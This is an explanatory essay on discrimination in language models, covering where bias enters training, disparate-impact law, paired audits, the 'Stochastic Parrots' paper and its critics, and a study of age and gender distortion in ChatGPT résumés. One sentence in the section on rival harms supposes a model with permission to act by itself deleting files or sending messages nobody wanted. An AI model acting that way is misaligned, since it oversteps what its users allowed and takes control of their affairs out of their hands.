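# Discrimination in language models and whether bias from training data is their main harm

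## What the claim says and what would test it

Language models are computer programs that predict the next piece of text. Products such as ChatGPT use them to write letters, answer questions and summarise files, and some organisations also use them to rate people, such as job applicants. The models learn from text that people wrote in unequal societies, and many researchers think their main harm is passing on that inequality. Others think the greater harm lies elsewhere, mainly in people's false beliefs about the systems. A much-cited 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" set out both positions.

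### How a model is made, and where bias can enter

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Engineers collect a vast body of text, mostly from the web, split it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right tokens a little more probable. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that the result is an estimate of how likely each continuation is in a given context, not a store of ready-made sentences.

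The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on sample answers and, in many cases, on human ratings. To use ratings, they have people choose the better of two answers, train a second program called a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a removable filter over a neutral core. At deployment, the company freezes the weights and builds a product around the model, with standing instructions, safety filters and sometimes web search. Users enter prompts, and a person or another program acts on the output.

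Bias for or against a group can enter at any of these points, beginning with the choice of text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved copies of open models from different moments in training. They used pairs of sentences, one of which might call Italians lazy and its twin call them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no preference. In one small model, OLMo 2 1B, the score climbed most steeply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining and then levelled off. The team also measured how strongly the training text ties two words together, using pointwise mutual information:

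PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The value is above zero when a and b occur together more often than expected by chance. The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the text associated a group more closely with the stereotyped word than with its opposite. This held after the team controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The link was absent before training, steady from step 2,000 onward, and largely remained after post-training.

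That is good evidence of propagation, the passage of a pattern from training text into a model's outputs. But it is a correlation, found in models of at most 13 billion weights, and the tests measure preferences between two sentences rather than decisions about people. Removing the offending text also may not remove the bias. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit, leaving Reddit out brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

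Developers do remove some text before pretraining, though, using filters meant to catch hateful or pornographic pages. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had caught, a blocklist of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. The sample deliberately over-represented cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure may exaggerate how often the filters err in ordinary use. Even so, a word list can keep text that mentions a group out of a model's training data, whatever that text says about the group.

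Bias can also enter through human ratings. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, gave 17 reward models the same material in mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 17 predicted human preferences less accurately in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average. The models also scored the mainstream versions higher. But on pairs that people had written or translated, six models favoured the mainstream version and nine the AAE version, which suggests that part of the penalty was for stilted machine translation rather than for the dialect. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reports that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes.

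Bias can also enter through the prompt, where a name, a pronoun or a turn of phrase can indicate who is asking or who is under discussion. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses real conversations between users and models to measure how identity cues in a user's wording affect the answers. The last entry point is how people use the output. A score can do a great deal of damage if an employer's software rejects everyone below a cut-off, but it does little if a recruiter glances at it and ignores it.

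These sources are hard to tell apart, as *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) illustrates. The researchers had four successive versions of one open model, OLMo 3 7B, write stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that did not state the worker's sex. Compared with the version fresh from pretraining, the odds that the story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after one stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the next and 3.14 times after the last. (Odds 3.14 times as high raise a 50% chance to about 76%.) The original model's stereotypes about which jobs are women's jobs persisted despite this shift. The text used in the first stage of post-training contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which the researchers consider too little to explain the shift. The original model cannot follow instructions,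 so it received a differently worded prompt, which may account for some of the first increase but not the later ones.

So pretraining seems to have set the pattern across jobs, while post-training moved the overall level. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of caste bias in matchmaking, lists the comparisons that would isolate each source: the same model before and after post-training, the same prompt with and without the identity cue, and models whose training texts differ in known ways. Few studies of commercial products can make all three comparisons, because outsiders seldom have access to the earlier versions or the training data.

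### Discrimination and harm

Discrimination is unjustified disadvantage that falls more heavily on one group than another, where the groups are defined by traits such as race, sex, age or disability. A firm discriminates if it rejects good applicants from one group more readily than equally good applicants from another. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, as when a recruiter rejects a résumé because it has a woman's name on it. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it burdens one group more. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff excludes more women than men, even if whoever set it didn't intend that.

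The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* recounts that the employer required a certain level of schooling or a passed test for its best-paid departments, and that the Court held the policy unlawful because of its effect on racial minorities. The National Law Review sets out how a disparate impact claim now proceeds. The worker identifies a practice that causes the unequal result. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. For Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these rules, the central question is whether a screening device measures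 what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) wants the same question asked of AI screeners.

Disparate impact matters for language models because a program can sort people unequally without anyone intending it. It is also the part of discrimination law under the most pressure. The EEOC has stopped pursuing charges that rest on disparate impact alone, and in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the agency's guidelines on the subject are unconstitutional. The statute remains in force and private individuals can still sue under it, though Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case about disparate-impact liability is on its way to the Supreme Court.

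Systemic discrimination is broader than either legal category. It is disadvantage produced by the ordinary working of institutions, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a mostly white firm that recruits through its employees' friends keeps hiring white people without anyone having chosen that outcome. A language model could fairly easily become part of such a pattern, since a thousand employers who buy the same screening product would all be screening applicants with the same bias.

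Researchers sort the resulting harms by what the person loses. Allocational harm denies a group goods or opportunities, as when a screening program leaves qualified Black applicants off the shortlist. Representational harm portrays a group in a damaging way, as when a model describes a man every time it is asked to describe an ideal engineer for a job advertisement. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, also count quality-of-service harm, in which a tool works worse for some people, as when a résumé assistant garbles text written by speakers of African American English (AAE).

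### Three claims in one

The statement that language models' main harm is the discrimination they take over from their training data contains three claims:

1. Training data carry social bias into the outputs.
2. The outputs disadvantage people in decisions that matter.
3. This harm outweighs the others.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. To show that data carry bias into outputs, a researcher has to compare the two and say what an unbiased output would look like. Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024) point out in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination* that some studies measure models against reality and others against an ideal. If 90% of the nurses in a model's stories are women, the model may match labour statistics but fail a standard of equal portrayal. If the outputs are more skewed than the data, the model has amplified the bias as well as passing it on. If post-training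 has overcorrected, turning a bias against a group into a preference for it, the model may discriminate in a way that doesn't come directly from the web text.

Disadvantage in decisions is separate from stereotyped output. A model can write stereotyped stories but score résumés evenly, or the reverse, and a skewed score hurts an applicant only if somebody uses it. Showing that discrimination outweighs the other harms would also require evidence about those harms.

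The main rival in that comparison is harm from false beliefs about the technology, such as the belief that the program looks facts up. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey in which 45% of respondents thought that an AI system answering a question finds the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6% thought a human writes the replies. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns, and regular users did no better, at 27%. Systems with web search can look things up, but the database idea is still wrong for them. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which presents a teaching game, notes that what the model writes may not match the search results.

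Another belief is that AI systems are neutral. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) gathers studies in which people described AI systems as objective and impartial, in one case even when the systems reproduced biases from their training data. The evidence from hiring is mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people judged AI decisions on job applications fairer than human ones, and another in which applicants tended to see AI screening as less fair. A third belief is that sentient AI already exists. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a representative survey in which about 20% of US adults held this view.

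These figures measure people's beliefs, not harm. Such beliefs can lead to harm through overreliance, which means trusting an output more than its reliability warrants. A person who thinks the program looked something up has little reason to check it. Two other candidates for the main harm involve neither prejudice nor confusion. In deliberate misuse, someone who understands the tool uses it for fraud or to break into computers. In faulty autonomous action, a model with permission to act by itself deletes files or sends messages when nobody wanted it to.

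### What would make a harm the main one

The "main" harm could be the one that affects the most people, hurts each person most, is hardest to undo, or contributes most to other harms. These measures can rank the same harms differently. Suppose that in one year a discriminatory screening program denies 20,000 applicants one interview each, and ten people die after following medical advice they wrongly thought a program had looked up. The discrimination affects far more people, but the deaths are more severe and can't be undone. Even the ranking by severity depends on what counts as a single harm, since an applicant whom the same program rejects at fifty firms may be out of work for years.

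The ranking changes again if we count how one harm contributes to another. An employer who believes that a hiring program is neutral will not test it, so its bias goes undetected and applicants lose interviews. The training data and the false belief were both necessary for those losses, so attributing all of them to either one decides the ranking in advance. Anyone who calls a harm the main one therefore has to name the measure and say how they treat shared causes.

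Yun and colleagues would object to comparing harms by their consequences. Following the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, they argue that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people, whatever happens afterwards, so a tally of consequences leaves out part of the wrong. This is a serious point about what to count, but it does not rank harms, which a claim about the *main* harm requires.

### The paired audit

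Much of the evidence on whether model outputs disadvantage people comes from paired audits. An auditor submits two cases that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the results. Economists had already used this method on human employers by sending matched applications to real vacancies.

Here is an invented example. An auditor takes 500 résumés and submits each one twice, once as Daniel Reed and once as Danielle Reed. Program A recommends an interview for 260 Daniels and 250 Danielles, or 52% against 50%, a gap of 2 pp. Program B produces exactly the same totals. The pairs behind them look quite different:

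| Result for the pair | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Interview for both | 245 | 200 |
| Interview for Daniel only | 15 | 60 |
| Interview for Danielle only | 5 | 50 |
| Interview for neither | 235 | 190 |

Only the split pairs are evidence of which name does better. If neither name had an advantage, each split pair would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so the auditor has some reason to think Program A favours Daniel. With 110 tosses, a split of 60 to 50 or more uneven, in either direction, happens about 39% of the time, so the auditor cannot rule out chance for Program B. Program B has a different defect, because changing the name changed its answer in 110 of 500 pairs, sometimes in favour of one name and sometimes the other.

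Because only the name differs within each pair, an imbalance too large for chance must come from the name. A paired audit is therefore well suited to finding disparate treatment, but poorly suited to finding disparate impact. For example, a program that marks down every career break will treat a matched Daniel and Danielle alike, but it will still turn away more women because more women have taken career breaks. Names are also imperfect signs, since they can suggest class or age as well as sex or race.

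An audit of a finished product also cannot show whether the imbalance came from web text, filters, raters or the wording of the prompt, or whether any employer relied on the scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes screeners that seem neutral between groups only because they cannot tell a strong candidate from a weak one. A program that gave every résumé seven out of ten would pass any paired audit, so an auditor who finds no imbalance also has to check that the scores follow the applicants' qualifications.

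## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper of 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known account of why language models would pick up prejudice and why people would believe what the models write. Two of its four authors, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, were at the University of Washington, where Bender is a professor of linguistics. The other two, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had jointly led Google's AI ethics team.

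Developers were rapidly making language models larger at the time. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million weights and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 570 gigabytes. "Stochastic Parrots" asked whether a model could be too big. Much of its answer rests on the claims that text from the web carries prejudice and that readers mistake a program's text for a person's considered words.

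### From the web to the training data

Bender and colleagues describe how some groups come to be underrepresented in training data. Internet access is uneven, so young people and residents of rich countries write a disproportionate share of the web. Developers then favour certain sites. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors find that only 8.8% to 15% are women or girls. Harassment also drives people away. "Stochastic Parrots" cites research on Twitter users who received death threats and then lost their own accounts, while the accounts that had sent the threats stayed up.

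Groups that leave the big sites may write elsewhere, but developers are less likely to find them there. Some older people, for example, discuss age discrimination on personal blogs, which attract fewer links, and the programs that collect web pages find them by following links. Developers then filter the pages they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the web pages that most resembled the ones Reddit users had linked to. The makers of another large collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. "Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of "twink", slang for a slim young gay man. Banning such words also removes pages that gay people wrote for each other. Stranisci and colleagues found much the same fault when they tested filters five years later.

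Collecting more text does not solve this, because a bigger sample from a slanted source has the same slant. If men write two-thirds of the posts on a site, they will have written about two-thirds of the sample whether a developer takes a million posts or a billion.

From all this the authors conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the population. That is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The Reddit survey describes the people who chose the links, not the people who wrote the pages, and a count of male users is not a count of misogynistic sentences. The nearest thing to a direct count is a study they cite that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. They have firmer evidence that models learn whatever slant is there. BERT, for example,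 associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and texts about mental illness made too much of gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction. (The linguist Philip Resnik goes further and argues that models built this way cannot avoid bias.)

Attitudes also change after a training set is collected, so a model can preserve outdated ones, a danger Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more articles about shootings of Black people, wrote them sooner, and revised the articles on earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned the older version. Movements that the press ignores may never enter the data. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. Developers now release new models far more often than that suggests, but they add new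 text to the old text instead of replacing it.

"Stochastic Parrots" recommends choosing training text deliberately and collecting no more than developers can document. Without documentation, nobody knows what is in the data, and people harmed by it have no evidence to cite.

### Why fluent text seems to mean something

When people talk, each has something to get across and some idea of what the other already knows. Listeners rely on this to work out what a sentence means. Readers do the same with a writer they have never met, forming a rough picture of who the writer is and what they want. Bender and colleagues argue that this habit is so strong that people apply it to any fluent text, including text from a program.

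"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that the meaning readers find in a language model's text is an illusion they create themselves. According to the paper, a model learns only which words follow which, and its training never involves communicating with anyone. Its text is therefore not based on an intention to communicate or on a model of the world or the reader. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, and calls it a stochastic parrot. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, since the program selects words by their probability.

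"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for its truth. Such text looks exactly like the writing of a person or a newspaper that can be held accountable.

### How bias and the reader's mistake combine

One example in "Stochastic Parrots" is calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", which treats the sexism as normal and the woman as childish. A list of slurs would not catch this use of the word, and a model trained on enough such text can produce it.

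Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to summarise a complaint, and the summary mentions a female employee's "tantrum", a word the model learned from its training text. The manager believes the summary because it reads as if somebody had studied the complaint and weighed it. If the manager knew that nobody had, the obvious next step would be to read the complaint itself. Instead, the manager passes the woman over for promotion. If text like this reaches the web, later models learn from it, and the stereotype becomes a little more common in the data.

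On this account, the harm starts with prejudice in the training data, and readers make it much worse by mistakenly treating the model's words as authoritative. Bender said in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an interview with Lynch (2022), that hype helps companies sell supposedly objective systems that reproduce oppression.

In other examples in the paper, bias does harm even though nobody mistakes the model's text for a person's. When a language model is part of a program that sorts people or their documents, its bias can deny someone an opportunity even if nobody reads its output. A woman who reads the "tantrum" summary of her own complaint may also be hurt by it, even if she knows that a program wrote it. Bender and colleagues say this harm occurs whether or not the text is labeled as AI-generated.

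In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation program turned his Arabic post, "good morning", into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. "Stochastic Parrots" uses the case to show that people trust a translation because it is fluent. It does not show that prejudice in the training data caused the error, which may have been an ordinary mistranslation. Prejudice could still have played a part later, if the police were more willing to believe such a sentence from a Palestinian than from someone else.

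The multiplier is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment that measures it. Researchers could give readers the same biased summary, tell half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that a program did, and compare how the two groups treat the woman. The result is hard to predict, because some people would trust the program more, as the findings on perceived objectivity suggest, and others would dismiss what it wrote.

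### DeepMind's taxonomy

Later in 2021 a group mostly from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put the two claims into separate boxes. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, list 21 risks in six areas. Prejudice in the output belongs mainly to the first area and the user's misplaced trust mainly to the fifth:

| | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Human-computer interaction |
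|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model accurately reflects language, including the unjust and toxic parts of its training data | Products that talk with their users, and the way companies design them |
| Typical harms | Stereotyping, unfair loss of jobs or credit, hateful text, worse performance for some groups | Unsafe use, misplaced trust, disclosure of private information |
| Status in 2021 | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination: "observed" | Overreliance on human-like systems: "anticipated" |

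On the first cause, Weidinger and colleagues point out that a developer trains a model to match its training text as closely as possible, so a model that does this well will also reproduce the prejudice in that text. They cite a test in which GPT-3 completed an analogy by linking "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases, and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%. They add that a model can exaggerate a small bias in the data.

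On the second cause, the taxonomy complicates the idea that false belief causes the harm. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which people gave more credence to information from a more human-like chatbot, and responded to it socially, even though they knew it was not human. If that is right, telling users that the program is not human will help less than one might hope. The remedy would also have to address design features such as the first name, the claim to feelings and the friendly question about the user's day.

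The paper's categories overlap in two places. A voice assistant with a woman's name that answers "your wish is my command" promotes a stereotype, but the paper classifies this as a human-computer interaction harm because the company's designers chose the name and the reply. False information falls under misinformation, a separate category, although much of its harm also depends on users believing it.

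The labels "observed" and "anticipated" reflect how much evidence existed in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, not how large the harms are. Overreliance has since been observed, most visibly when lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Weidinger and colleagues also do not rank the six areas. Separating the risks makes each one easier to study and to assign to someone, but a case like the "tantrum" summary, where the harm comes from a combination of risks, does not fit neatly under any one of them.

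### What the authors ranked first

"Stochastic Parrots" argues that environmental impact should be the first consideration, although people often cite the paper as the source of the view that inherited bias is the main harm. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The environmental argument is partly about inequality, because the people most exposed to floods and rising seas, in Sudan or the Maldives, are among the least likely to have a model that works in their language.

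The paper became famous before it was published. On 2 December 2020, Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her after a dispute over it, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021). Google said that she had resigned. Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct. TIME reports that both women say Google forced them out. The published paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit three more contributors who are not in the author list. The dispute shows how much the subject mattered to Google, but it is not evidence for or against the paper's argument.

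The authors' response to an open letter in March 2023 is a better guide to their priorities. The letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, cited their paper and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms already under way. They wrote that companies exploit workers and take data without permission, that a flood of synthetic media reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information, and that power is becoming concentrated in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring "active harms" was a privilege some people did not have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

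Bias is only half of the second item in that list, next to the damage to information. The statement also repeats the point that talk of digital minds deceives people into thinking a sentient being produced the text, so that they trust it uncritically and blame the program instead of the company. As a cause of harm, the statement emphasizes the decisions of the firms that build and sell the systems more than the data or the user.

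Mitchell, Bender and Gebru, three of the four people who wrote the paper, have since emphasized different problems. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) began her list of gaps in the industry's approach with the relation between what goes into a model and what comes out, which is close to the concern about training data. When Gulan (2026) asked Bender about the most urgent security risks, she began with unchecked spills of synthetic text into the information ecosystem. The published summary of Gebru's conversation with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, featured the environmental toll of data centres and the conduct of technology executives. They were answering different questions, and the order of a list is weak evidence of a ranking, but none of this supports the idea that the four agree that inherited bias is the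 main harm.

### The charge of one-sidedness

In January 2021, the philosopher of science Michael Lissack attacked a circulating draft of the paper in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*. Lissack (2021) calls the draft advocacy presented as research. He says it lists drawbacks without benefits, scarcely mentions opposing views and depends on twelve unstated assumptions. One is that a development is fair only if it also benefits the worst off. Another is that there are wise curators who can select text without bias. Lissack asks who these curators would be and what would stop them from censoring words they disliked.

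The question about curators is a good one, because choosing what to include requires a view of what belongs there, and the paper says more about the faults of scraping than about how a committee would settle disagreements. The complaint about benefits is only partly fair. The published version discusses better speech recognition, which gives deaf people captions, and whether other methods could deliver it. But it never compares the size of a benefit with the size of a harm. Lissack overreaches when he groups the paper with the case of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented his data, because leaving out the other side is a different fault from fabrication.

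Lissack's agreement with "Stochastic Parrots" matters more to the question of the main harm than his objections do. He thinks it is dangerous to pass off GPT-3's paragraphs as coherent thought, and wants the public warned of this continually. Though a hostile critic, he accepts the half of the paper's argument about mistaken readers and disputes the half about prejudice and what to do about it.

### Whether "parrot" still describes the models

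Another criticism is that the metaphor no longer fits, and perhaps never did. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical study, argues that the same reasoning would wrongly rule out understanding in animals. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that understand things, so training on pattern recognition might also produce understanding. The study also cites interpretability research, in which scientists examine the numbers inside a model as it runs and have found structured representations of concepts and of the relations between them.

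That evidence bears on one of the three things the paper denies, that the text rests on a model of the world. It does not show that the program intends to communicate or that it is responsible for what it writes. A program could represent the world very well even if no court or reader could hold it to its word.

Bender has kept to her position. In a 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, she argued that language models do not really understand. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she responded to the objection that people are parrots too, since they also repeat phrases they have heard. She said people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them and they want to tell someone something. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (June 2026), Bender and Inie traced much of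 the confusion to vocabulary. They advise writers to describe what people build a system to do, name people as the ones who act, and drop metaphors of thinking.

Mitchell offers a narrower defence in a later blog post, where she explains that "parroting" meant recombining short stretches of text according to what is likely to follow, not repeating text word for word. She applies the phrase to language models, not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them. She uses it to name the logical error of concluding that something is intelligent because it is fluent.

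Mitchell's version still holds as the technology improves, but Bender's sometimes does not. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that answers questions at random. But by late 2026, AI systems had proved several famous open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking programs had verified some of the proofs.

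A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so luck cannot explain such a result, and "haphazardly stitching together" describes it poorly. Bender's remark could be read as a point about the training goal, since predicting the next word is not the same as aiming at truth, but even that reading fits the models of 2021 better than those of 2026, because post-training rewards answers for qualities other than likelihood. The program can do work that people thought required understanding, though whether it understands its proof, in the sense of meaning something by it, is still a philosophical dispute.

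Underestimating a language model can also harm people. An employer who thinks a screening program only stitches phrases together may delete the names from résumés and consider the problem of bias solved. But a capable model may well infer an applicant's sex or age from the rest of the résumé and score the applicant accordingly. Weidinger and colleagues listed the correct inference of private information as a risk in 2021.

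As language models become more capable, the reason people trust their biased output also changes. "Stochastic Parrots" described readers who mistakenly saw a competent author behind the text. Someone who has watched a model answer hard questions correctly for a year has good reason to trust it on similar questions. They go wrong if they extend that trust to its opinion of a job applicant, which can't be checked the way a proof can.

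## Women made younger: from web text to ChatGPT's résumés

Few studies trace a single distortion from society to a model's output. The fullest attempt, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, October 2025), examined how old working women appear to be. Age suits this purpose because it can be checked against US Census records of workers' ages, whereas nobody can look up whether nurses are more caring than surgeons.

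### The workforce, the web and nine models

According to the census, working women are not systematically younger than working men. The share of women in an occupation did not correlate significantly with its median age in any year from 2011 to 2023. Guilbeault and colleagues collected 657,035 Google images for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had three people judge the sex and age bracket of each face. In these images, however, the women were judged younger than the men. Women were also younger in collections of celebrity photographs, where birth dates give the true age, by 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. Together with several other collections, the study covered nearly 1.4 million images and videos.

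Famous actresses may really be younger than famous actors, so the celebrity photographs are weaker evidence of distortion than the comparison between Google's pictures of occupations and the census. The census gives age by sex only for five broad industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every year the team examined, yet Google's pictures showed the men as older. The tendency to show men as older was somewhat stronger for prestigious and well-paid jobs, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

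For text, the researchers used embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers measured whether each category lay closer to sentences about women or men, and to sentences about young or old people. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the two measures had a correlation of 0.87, so categories closer to men also tended to be closer to old people. "Secretary" lay towards the young and female end, and "chairman of the board" towards the old and male end. Eight other models showed the same pattern, including GPT-4 and older programs such as Word2Vec that produce only embeddings.

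Such pictures can also affect what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, those who searched Google for an occupation and uploaded a picture of a woman guessed that its workers were 5.46 years younger than did those who uploaded a picture of a man. People who had searched for unrelated things, such as apples, also guessed younger ages for jobs they thought of as women's, by 2.15 years. Seeing pictures of the job widened that gap by 0.84 years. An expert consulted by Science Media Centre Spain for *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) mistakenly gave the widening as 5.46 years.

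### What ChatGPT wrote and how it scored it

In June 2024 the team asked GPT-4o mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to write a résumé for a named applicant, with a date of birth, a graduation date and years of relevant experience. They paired each of 16 women's and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age, with each of 54 occupations. They made each request 20 times, which produced 34,560 résumés.

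The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. Résumés that ChatGPT wrote without being given a name fell in between. In a separate batch, ChatGPT chose the applicant's sex itself, and the men were again older, by 1.3 years, so the particular names do not explain the result. The gap is modest, but the researchers had supplied only a name and a job. A woman who asks for a first draft can correct her date of birth but may not notice that the draft also understates her experience.

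Next, the team had the same program score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. Over thirty years that difference comes to about 1.2 points, which would matter mostly where an employer ranks applicants or sets a cut-off. Older men received the highest scores, but among the young, women scored above men, so the program did not score women lower at every age.

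Stanford University's headline, *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, needs qualifying because older women did worse than older men but better than younger women.

In the scoring stage, the program scored résumés that it had written itself, and these differed in more than the name. If it had given a 55-year-old man a fuller career than a 55-year-old woman, an unbiased scorer would still have put him ahead. Separating bias in the scoring from differences in the résumés would require a paired audit, in which the same résumés are scored again with the names swapped. The result also comes from one small model from 2024, and models' hiring preferences have changed between generations.

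Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias, but their study cannot show that the bias grew between the data and the output. They measured it mostly in age brackets for the pictures, in correlations for the embeddings and in years for the résumés, so nobody can tell from these results whether 1.6 years is larger or smaller than the gap in GPT-4o mini's training text.

### How a pattern passes through a model, and how it can grow

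A small invented example shows how amplification could happen. Suppose the words "the nurse said" appear 100 times in the training text, followed by "she" 90 times and by "he" 10 times. Call the model's probability for "she" *p*. Training adjusts *p* to make the average penalty for wrong predictions as small as possible:

L(p) = −[0.9 × ln(p) + 0.1 × ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is 0.69 if *p* is 0.5, 0.33 if it is 0.9 and 0.47 if it is 0.99. It is lowest at exactly 0.9, so a perfectly trained model reproduces the proportion in its data, and propagation requires no malfunction.

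The program must still choose a word, and the result depends on how it chooses:

| Rule for choosing the word | Share of "she" |
|---|---|
| Draw at random according to the probabilities | 90% |
| Draw at random at a temperature of 0.7 | about 96% |
| Always take the likeliest word | 100% |

Temperature is a setting that makes likely words likelier still when it is below 1. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 100%. At 0.7, the setting in the résumé test, odds of 9 to 1 become about 23 to 1. Under the last rule, male nurses disappear altogether, though they made up a tenth of the examples. The bias has grown without any new data. (The résumé results held at other temperatures, so this setting alone did not produce them.)

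Real models do more than count what follows a phrase. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models on scenes that included a concept associated with women but didn't connect it to the person in the scene. The models gave the person's gender as female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% when the concept was neutral. Across all the concepts, this indirect effect was 73% as large as the effect of linking the concept directly to the person.

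The speech-translation models in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) did not closely follow the gender that each term most often had in their training data. The nurse example explains why a model can pick up a bias from its data, but the frequency of a word in the data does not reliably predict what a given model will write.

A bias can also grow when a model's output becomes training text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies and then repeatedly on biographies it had generated. They tested how much better it recognised people's professions for one sex than for the other. Their summary score for this gap, where higher is worse, rose from 13.2 after the human text to 15.8 after one round of generated text and 20.4 after four. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved in the first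 of those rounds, so a developer who watched only general quality would have missed the change.

With another method of generating the biographies, however, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. The experiment is also harsher than ordinary training, because each round replaced the human biographies with generated ones instead of adding new text to the old.

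### Experiments that change the training text

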